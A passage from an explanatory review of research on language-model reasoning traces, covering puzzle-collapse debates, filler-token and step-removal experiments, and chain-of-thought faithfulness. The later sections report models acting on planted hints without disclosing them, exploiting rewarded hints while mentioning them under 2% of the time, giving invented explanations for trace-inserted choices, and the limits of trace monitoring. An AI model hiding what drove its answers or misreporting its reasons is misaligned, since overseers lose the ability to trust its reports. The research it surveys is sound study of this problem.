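Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. The comment, written largely by the model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- **Output length.** A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models also broke off long lists on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
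- **Impossible puzzles.** With a boat that holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. The study had included such cases and counted them as failures.
- **Format.** Asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a small number of trials.

The second objection is correct. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

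The objection about length explains less. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, but argues that they stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. In the revised paper, however, the first illegal move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255, so those failures weren't caused by cutting the list short.

Small random slips don't fully explain the collapse either. Suppose every move carries the same risk of error, and half the attempts have gone wrong by move 50. Then about 35% of attempts at the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, should fail, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle nearly every time. It also sometimes made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10. So the risk per move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 with no randomness in its choice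 of tokens, and the model collapsed at similar sizes or earlier.

The programming result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out step by step themselves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so its solution is probably common in training data. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow programming tools because they wanted to test whether a model can follow many steps on its own, but a program is enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

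### Retests on newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns, and they often moved disks back and forth in legal moves that got no closer to the goal.

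The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Shojaee and colleagues object that a boat for four changes the nature of the puzzle. Both results suggest that the number of moves is a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

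*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, reports a more detailed retest. The models included GPT-5.2 at low effort, and the prompt gave the best strategy for each puzzle. Models generally did better when asked for one move per call, with only the current position in the prompt, than when asked for the whole solution at once. But a wrong move was then permanent, because the next call started from the wrong position.

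They tried to prevent such errors by repeating each call until one move led the others by three votes. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5.2 had these success rates:

| Checkers of each color | Moves | One move per call, with voting (%) | With lookahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 80 |

Using voting alone, GPT-5.2 failed every time with 15 checkers of each color but nearly always succeeded with 16. It failed because in a few positions it chose the same wrong move more than half the time, so more votes could not correct the mistake. Different models had trouble with mostly different positions. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, errors were rare and evenly spread, and voting worked well.

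The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's own method. When the votes disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the software takes a vote on the overlapping predictions. A bad move tends to cause trouble soon afterwards, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Somewhat longer written reasoning fixed mistakes that no number of isolated answers could. The best length was long enough to expose a mistake but too short for errors to accumulate.

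These results fit neither side of the original dispute very well. Output limits can't explain a failure on a single move, and a simple limit on the number of steps can't explain why 16 checkers were easier than 15. GPT-5.2 also handled solutions of more than 300 moves, while the 2025 models' accuracy had collapsed on Checker Jumping puzzles of only 24 moves. However, GPT-5.2 had a better strategy in its prompt and a program managing the calls.

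Pushkin and Abbé's results on GPT-5.2 neither confirm nor refute Bubeck's claim, because that model came before GPT-5.5, the first he considers free of the problem. The article in Quanta Magazine doesn't identify the training quirk that he blames for the collapse. A direct test would be to give the newer models the original puzzles without tools. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published findings similar to Apple's, told Quanta that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

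## Whether the content of the text matters

Researchers test which parts of a trace a model uses by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Removing the whole trace can't show this. If the model uses the written steps to compute its answer, changing a number should change the answer, and replacing the calculation with dots should remove most of the benefit. If the text mainly gives the network extra forward passes, or makes the problem more like something in its training data, much of the wording could change without hurting performance.

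The timing of the change also matters. A model does worse when it must work without a step from the start than when it receives a finished text with that step removed, because the finished text still contains results that the step helped produce.

### Dots instead of steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to answer after a row of dots. On certain artificial tasks, the dots worked as well as a chain of thought. But the networks learned to use the dots only when their training also included written steps for the same task that could be carried out in parallel. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly.

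More recent models can use filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without reasoning text. Adding filler, such as a count starting "1 2 3", raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in some open models:

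| Task | Model | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Adding two facts, such as two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Solving a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Solving a short system of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because a token can draw only on the text before it. Because Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, the researchers gave it an empty thinking block to suppress its usual trace.

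Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the network computes at the dots. They used the logit lens, which converts the network's state at any layer into the token that state makes most likely. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as in a direct answer. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The computation over dots therefore looks like a direct answer with more room for computation, as the theory of padding would suggest.

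The network's state at the dots also affects the answer. When the researchers copied that state from one equation problem into another, the answer changed in about 35% of cases, though it became the first problem's answer in only 6%. So text without content can help a large model, at least on problems with a few steps. These experiments don't show that it can replace a trace of thousands of tokens.

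### Traces from another problem

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), from Kambhampati's group, trained transformers from scratch on formal planning tasks, such as finding a path through a maze. Some learned from the steps of a correct search, others from steps that belonged to unrelated problems. Those trained on unrelated steps did about as well on new problems as the others, and in some cases better.

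Like the 2024 experiment with dots, this one used networks trained specially for the test, so it doesn't show how R1 or its successors use their own traces.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues ran a similar comparison on existing reasoning models in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). They collected traces from three Qwen3 models and from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, gave the part before the cut back to the model with the question, and made it answer immediately with a single letter. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered 31% to 42% of questions correctly with no trace and 49% to 73% with the full trace.

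They then replaced the trace with other text of the same length. The ranges cover all five models and both tests:

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no text (points) |
|---|---|
| Its own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Its own trace with the tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Unlike the maze networks, these models gained almost nothing from a trace from another question, and some did much worse, perhaps because they adopted its conclusion. Random tokens didn't help much either. This doesn't contradict the results with dots, because Brauer and colleagues used orderly filler on simpler tasks and included five examples with filler in each prompt.

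Relevant text can also mislead. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. When the second model was given 80% of such a trace from GPQA Diamond and had to answer immediately, it repeated the same wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time and answered correctly 16% to 25% of the time. When it could continue the reasoning first, it answered correctly 26% to 50% of the time. The second model would probably have gotten some of these questions wrong anyway, but the difference between the two conditions is good evidence that models can recover from mistakes already in the text. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored a corrupted step.

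### Shuffled words and sentences

A trace often states the answer near its end, so part of the gain in these experiments could come from copying it. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) checked for this. They gave one model's written reasoning to a second model (sometimes a copy of the first) and asked the second model for the answer. Removing every sentence that declared an answer made little or no difference.

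They also shuffled the text in several ways. These are the results for one pairing of models:

| Text given to the second model | MMLU-Pro (%) | Hard competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words in random order | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Intact | 84.2 | 72.3 |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered, and even in random order, the words gave more than half the benefit on MMLU-Pro. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the words had to come from reasoning about the question. Wang and Wei conclude that a finished chain of thought helps mainly through its words and the words next to them, and that the overall argument contributes little.

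That conclusion fits Kambhampati's view that a trace acts as a memory cue for the model, but the conclusion applies only to reading. If someone shuffles the sentences of the pencil solution, the numbers 168, 72 and 18 are still there, and a reader can pick out the last result without following the argument. The writer, however, needed the order, because they had to work out 168 before subtracting 96 from it. Shuffling a finished text therefore can't show whether the order mattered while the model was writing it.

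Word order also matters more in mathematics. On the hard competition problems, words in random order provided only about 40% of the benefit. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, shuffling removed most of the benefit on both tests, possibly because they shuffled tokens, which can break up words and numbers.

### The same reasoning in more words

If extra tokens helped simply by adding computation, a wordier version of the same reasoning should be more accurate. Wang and Reid tested this on 25 models in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026). They had each model answer the same question many times, then paired unedited responses that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Another model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

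On MATH-500, when longer and shorter responses had matching plans, the longer ones were 0.5 points less accurate for most reasoning models, which is close to no difference. The exceptions were DeepSeek's own distilled R1 models, which gained 1.9 points from the longer versions. Independent copies built from the same base model, teacher and recipe showed about no gain. Without matching plans, longer responses can look much worse, because models tend to write more when they are having trouble with a problem.

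When longer responses did better, the benefit depended on what the extra text contained. Longer responses that were better than the shorter ones they were paired with were more likely to include checks, such as substituting a result back into the equation. Restating or elaborating on a point made no difference.

Wang and Reid also had models rewrite reasoning in concise and verbose versions with the same calculations. They then hid the numbers and asked a model to answer from the text. The verbose versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In a related experiment, padding the concise version with fluent text that contained no reasoning barely changed accuracy. So good wording can help a little, but length alone explains very little of the benefit. These results are consistent with the depth argument, because it requires tokens that carry new intermediate results, and a restatement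 carries none.

### Forbidding "wait"

Words such as "wait" and "hmm" are the part of a trace that most resembles a person thinking. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) prevented a model from writing these and six similar words or phrases, including "but" and "alternatively". Its average score on six mathematics tests went from 43.9 to 44.0, and its responses became 30.6% shorter.

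The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, so it had learned to write "wait" by imitating R1's outputs. Inserting one "wait" into a response that had none made another about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions.

The experiment also limited responses to 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 AIME problems, the unmodified model's responses averaged 7,410 tokens, so many were probably cut off before they reached an answer. Forbidding the words shortened the responses and let more of them finish, which could have hidden a loss in reasoning quality. Accuracy still fell slightly on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. A model can also check its work without writing "wait", so the result shows more about the effect of removing the words than about the effect of removing the checking.

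### Removing one sentence at a time

Step necessity is how often removing one step from a trace changes the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured it for 16 models on up to six tasks, including grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions and judging whether a review was positive. They asked each model to reason step by step. They then split the response into sentences, removed one, and asked the model to answer again from the question and the remaining sentences. They also measured sufficiency, which is how often the model gave its original answer when shown only the question and one sentence.

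They combined step necessity with the gain from written reasoning and found three patterns, using 20 points and 20% as the dividing lines:

| Pattern | Example | Gain from written steps (points) | Step necessity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning: the text helps and single steps matter | Nemotron-Ultra, GSM8K | 43 | 89 |
| Scaffolding: the text helps but single steps don't matter | DeepSeek-V3.2, GSM8K | 55 | 4 |
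| Decoration: neither the text nor single steps matter | Claude Opus 4.6, reviews | −5 | 15 |

The third pattern is the easiest to explain. A current model can tell that "very, very slow" is a complaint without writing anything, so it doesn't need the explanation it writes. GPT-5.4 had a step necessity of 0.1% on the reviews, and one sentence was enough 98% of the time.

Some of the more striking figures probably reflect failures of the test. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest step necessity on reviews, 88%, but a sufficiency of only 1.6%. Guessing between the two possible answers would match the original answer about half the time, so most of these requests probably produced no usable answer, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the output limit. Any removed sentence would then appear necessary.

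A similar problem affects the best-known example of scaffolding, Kimi K2.5. Written steps reportedly raised its GSM8K score by 94 points, but its step necessity was 1%. Without written steps, it got 2% right on GSM8K and 3% on the reviews. Basu and Chakraborty tried three formats for the direct prompt, got 0% with each, and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning. But 0% is far worse than guessing on a question with two options. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 also solved 31% of the equation problems with no reasoning or filler.

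Basu and Chakraborty also argue that reinforcement learning makes individual steps matter. The evidence for this is weak. The two R1 models they tested are distilled, meaning they learned by imitation. They classified Grok-4 as not trained by reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in their test, so they assumed what they wanted to show. Kimi-K2.5, a reasoning model, had very low step necessity on mathematics.

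For the closed models, the sentences came from the visible response, not the hidden trace. A model may work out the answer in its hidden trace and write an explanation afterwards, in which case removing a sentence from the explanation reveals little about the earlier reasoning.

### Removable does not mean useless

A low step necessity can also come from repetition. Suppose a model can do one operation without writing it down, and its working on the pencil problem has three lines:

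1. 14 × 12 = 168
2. 168 − 96 = 72
3. So 72 pencils are left.

The model then divides by 4 and answers 18. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes lines and asks for the answer again.

| Lines removed | Most advanced result left | Operations left | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1 | 18 |
| Line 1 | 72 | 1 | 18 |
| Line 2 | 72 | 1 | 18 |
| Line 3 | 72 | 1 | 18 |
| Lines 2 and 3 | 168 | 2 | Wrong |

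Removing any single line doesn't change the answer, so step necessity is zero. But the model can't solve the problem unless 72 appears somewhere. Either line 2 or line 3 can be removed only because the other remains.

Line 1 is dispensable for a different reason. The model needed 168 to work out 72, but it no longer needs 168 once 72 is on the page. Removing line 1 from the finished text therefore can't show whether the model needed it earlier. To test that, the researcher would have to remove line 1 and let the model write the rest again.

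Basu and Chakraborty consider the objection about repetition but draw the wrong conclusion from their own formula. They suppose that a trace contains *k* independent routes to the answer, each enough by itself. Removing one step can then disrupt at most one route in *k*, so

step necessity ≤ 1/*k*, and therefore *k* ≤ 1/step necessity

For GPT-5.4 on the reviews, the formula allows any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. In the pencil example, two mentions of 72 are enough to bring step necessity down to zero. Basu and Chakraborty reject the objection because they read the formula as requiring at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd.

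Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a test that can catch this kind of repetition. They alter a step by making small random changes to its numbers, ask for the answer straight after it, and measure how much the model's confidence in its original final answer changes. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

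score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

In the pencil solution, altering line 3 may have little effect while line 2 is intact. Once line 2 is altered, 72 appears only in line 3. If the model's confidence in 18 is then 0.80 with line 3 intact and 0.10 with line 3 altered, the second effect is 0.70 and the score is at least 0.35. Line 3 therefore counts as useful, although it is redundant in the original text.

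Even by this more forgiving measure, many steps had almost no effect. On the MATH set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy.

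The score still misses a step's effect on the steps the model would write next, because it measures only the effect on an answer given immediately afterwards. An early step, such as choosing which variable to solve for, may hardly change the immediate answer but determine the steps that follow. Later steps did score higher on average, as one would expect if early steps often affect the answer through later ones.

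A further experiment partly avoids this problem, because the model had to write new traces. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On MATH problems it had not trained on, its average response fell from 732 tokens to 488, and accuracy stayed at 88%. (They report a 66% reduction, but by their own figures it is 33%.) On GSM8K, responses became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. So the model did not need to write at least some of the original text, though this was much less than the half that could be deleted afterwards.

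A checking step that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so it looks useless in any trace that was already correct. The fair test is to introduce an error and see whether the check makes a difference. Zhao and colleagues changed numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one. By adjusting the network's internal state while it processed the ignored checks, they got the right answer in up to about 51% of those cases. An ignored check is better evidence of decorative text than a low step necessity, because the check could have corrected the answer and the model didn't use it.

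### Which results hold for large reasoning models

The most striking results come from small or specially trained networks. No one has shown that dots can match a full chain of thought in a large reasoning model, or that such a model would learn as well from traces from other problems. The finding that a model doesn't need the word "wait" comes from one small distilled model.

There is better evidence that the content must be relevant. Ballon and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned mainly by distillation, needed a trace about the right question, and so did gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and Reid likewise found no benefit from extra length in most reasoning models, including gpt-oss.

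The results for Kimi-K2.6 and Nemotron3-Super-120B indicate that large reasoning models also write a good deal of text that has little effect on the answer. The exact share is less certain, since it depends on the threshold and on how hard the problems are. MATH is fairly easy for a model like Kimi-K2.6, which may be able to answer some questions before it has written much. Every later step would then score low. Problems that the model can't solve without a long trace would be a stricter test.

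## Whether the text reports what the model is computing

A model's trace can leave out something that influenced the answer, even when the model needs the trace to reach that answer. Suppose the pencil problem comes with a note that a teacher believes the answer is 16. The model writes that 14 × 12 = 168 and 168 − 96 = 72, then assumes that the school keeps 8 pencils in reserve. That leaves 64 pencils, or 16 per classroom. The model uses every line, and changing the 64 would change the answer. But it added the reserve because of the note, which does not appear in the trace.

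Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace includes what led the model to its answer. Removing steps can show whether the model uses its text, but it wouldn't reveal a cause that the text omits. To detect an omission, researchers have to know one cause of the answer in advance, so most introduce one themselves.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biases into prompts that told models to write out their steps. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and answers attributed to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but the models didn't mention the biases in their written reasoning.

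Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a similar test of the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, fake metadata containing the answer, or a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a model had used a hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

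On average, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For hints like the one about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its trace and therefore mention hints more often. The rate rose at first but leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the training rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test scenarios it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. As in R1-Zero's training, the reward didn't depend on what the trace mentioned.

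Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived, that real tasks differ from multiple-choice quizzes, and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning.

### Why the rates vary so much

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. For R1 the share was 74.8%, almost twice what Anthropic had found for the same model. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, R1 may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

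The choice of judge can affect measured faithfulness more than the choice of model. For hints that cited a professor, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 53.9% of traces acknowledged the hint, while a keyword search backed by three other AI judges gave 97.3%. A keyword search counts a trace that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds, which a stricter judge may not count. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, also from 2026, Young concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single percentage can capture.

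The result also depends on whether the researcher reads the trace or the final answer. By keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a final answer is usually a short justification that leaves out most of the trace anyway. A user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

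Another objection is that any short account of a network's computation must be incomplete, because the network does so much in parallel. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) therefore argues that a missing hint may make a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. With larger computing budgets, models mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper also found that unmentioned hints can change the answer through the chain of thought, as the teacher's note does in the pencil example. This is a good reply to the claim that such traces have no effect on the answer. But the trace in the example also gives a false impression of why the model subtracted 8, which is worse than leaving something out.

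Clear cases of unfaithful reasoning are rarer when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The highest rate of such contradictions was 13%, while R1's rate was 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04%. These rates may underestimate unfaithfulness, because the method only catches hidden influences that produce a contradiction.

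### Reasons planted in the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to change models' answers by editing the trace instead of the question. They used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Normally, the three models they tested included Einstein in more than 99% of these lists. The researchers inserted a first-person instruction into the trace to leave Einstein out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (propagandists had co-opted Einstein's name). After the model continued the trace and wrote its list, they asked it why Einstein was missing.

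| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that kept the expected item (%) | Replies that gave the inserted reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9 | 14.2 |

The third column is strong evidence that these models act on what is written in their traces. The last column covers the explanations the models give afterwards. The trace contained the real reason, but the model usually gave a different one in its later explanation, such as a wish to cover a diversity of fields.

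R1's rates in the last column are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question after every list, including those that kept the expected item. Among the lists that dropped it, R1 may have given the plausible reason up to 63% of the time.

Hao and colleagues describe the behavior as concealment. They found that internal activity in Qwen3-8B during the false explanations correlated with a pattern associated with pleasing the user. The correlation, at most 0.56, doesn't establish that the model had identified the real reason and withheld it. The model may have produced a plausible answer to a "why" question without using the trace. People's reports of their own reasons are often unreliable too.

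### Finding the answer before the text reveals it

Hint experiments test for one known cause. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, instead compared the point at which a model's answer becomes detectable inside the network with the point at which its text reveals the answer. They studied R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and on the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. At successive points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

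1. A probe, which is a small classifier, used the network's internal activity over the text so far. The researchers had trained it on MMLU traces cut at random points, with the model's eventual answer as the target.
2. For a forced answer, they ended the thinking at that point and made the model choose an option immediately.
3. A reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question and the text so far. It predicted which option the model would choose, or gave no prediction if the text didn't yet favor one.

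If the final choice can be identified from the probe and the forced answer long before it can be identified from the text, the text shows the answer later than the network reaches it. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the model's answer is already settled internally. They don't mean that the model intends to deceive anyone.

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of more than 90% before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

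To measure the lag over a whole test, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the accuracy of each method rose along the trace:

gap = | average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of reader accuracy |

If the whole trace counts as length 1, the average slope is roughly the total rise in accuracy. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 75% to 95% and the reader's from 33% to 95%. The slopes are 0.20 and 0.62, so the gap is 0.42. The measured gaps were:

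| Model and test | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance for R1 and improved at about the same rate, so the text revealed the answer roughly as the model reached it. The probe was trained only on MMLU, which could have made it worse at detecting early answers on GPQA, but the forced answers, which don't depend on the probe, show the same pattern. For gpt-oss-120b, a gap remained on the hard questions, about half as large as on the easy ones.

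Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could identify the full-size R1's answer early in the trace. For the smallest distilled version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

Part of the gap on MMLU comes from how the comparison was set up. The reader was instructed not to solve the question and not to give an answer when in doubt, while the probe could use everything the network had computed about the question. Someone who knows history could also guess R1's answer to an easy history question before reading any of the trace.

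An answer that the probe detects early can still change. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90%. R1 then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

### Backtracking and stopping early

R1-Zero's "aha moment" did not show whether such words accompany any change inside the network. Boppana and colleagues had an AI model label the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%.

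These words therefore tend to appear when the model is less certain. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's prediction, since confident traces still contained about half as many. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in some cases and precede it in others, and the results changed with the threshold and window length. A single "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model has just changed its mind.

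Ending a trace once the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold can also save computation. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from the company where most of the team works, reports that a 95% threshold cut R1's tokens by 68% on MMLU, with 97% of the original accuracy, and by 33% on GPQA Diamond, with no loss. For gpt-oss-120b, the savings were 61% on MMLU and 26% on GPQA Diamond, with 95% and 98% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract mentions savings of up to 80% on MMLU. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, so some of the skipped text may have been useful, though mistakes by the probe could also explain the loss.

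### What a probe detects

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial problems with several named candidates. They probed the internal states of a small Qwen model, with its thinking mode off, at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted that name correctly 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same states to predict the model's final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

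The result was different for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. On MMLU questions, a probe that could use all the text so far predicted the final answer much better than the next candidate. This supports Boppana and colleagues, who used the same kind of question and a similar probe. But Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

Altering a model's internal activity is a stronger test than reading it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe of this activity to predict, sometimes successfully, whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activity along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new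 decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models steered toward a wrong answer sometimes made up facts to support it. So for some simple choices, the model decides first and then writes reasons for its decision.

### Problems the model cannot solve without writing

If the depth argument is right, a trace should follow the model's computation more closely when a problem takes more than one forward pass to solve than when one pass is enough. Several experiments support this prediction.

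On Han and colleagues' artificial problems, the probe could not predict the small Qwen model's answer better than chance before the reasoning began, yet the model got 98.7% of the problems right after writing out its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after the first step of reasoning that would eventually lead to a correct answer. The models already had that answer in fewer than 5% of cases, and it emerged gradually over later steps. But a late decision doesn't always build up gradually. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe three quarters of the way through the reasoning could predict a model's decision no better than the text-only baseline, but at the end it could predict the decision almost perfectly.

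In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B on mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten. Each problem came with a hint, and METR varied how much work the hints took to use. Some stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

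METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue. Only three traces plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This is a relaxed standard, because a trace that shows the calculation passes even if the model attributes the calculation to a dream. Under a stricter standard that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the traces were not reliably faithful, even for complex clues. The prompt also pushed models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

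A trace can reveal that the model used a clue even if it contains no acknowledgment of the clue. OpenAI's o3, shown only the problem and the model's response, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

More recent models show a similar difference between simple and complex hints. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 questions that it could usually or sometimes answer correctly. With a simple hint to a wrong option, models chose that option without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase, but the summary of its trace may have left out some mentions of the hint. With hints that required a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed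 such a hint generally wrote out the calculation.

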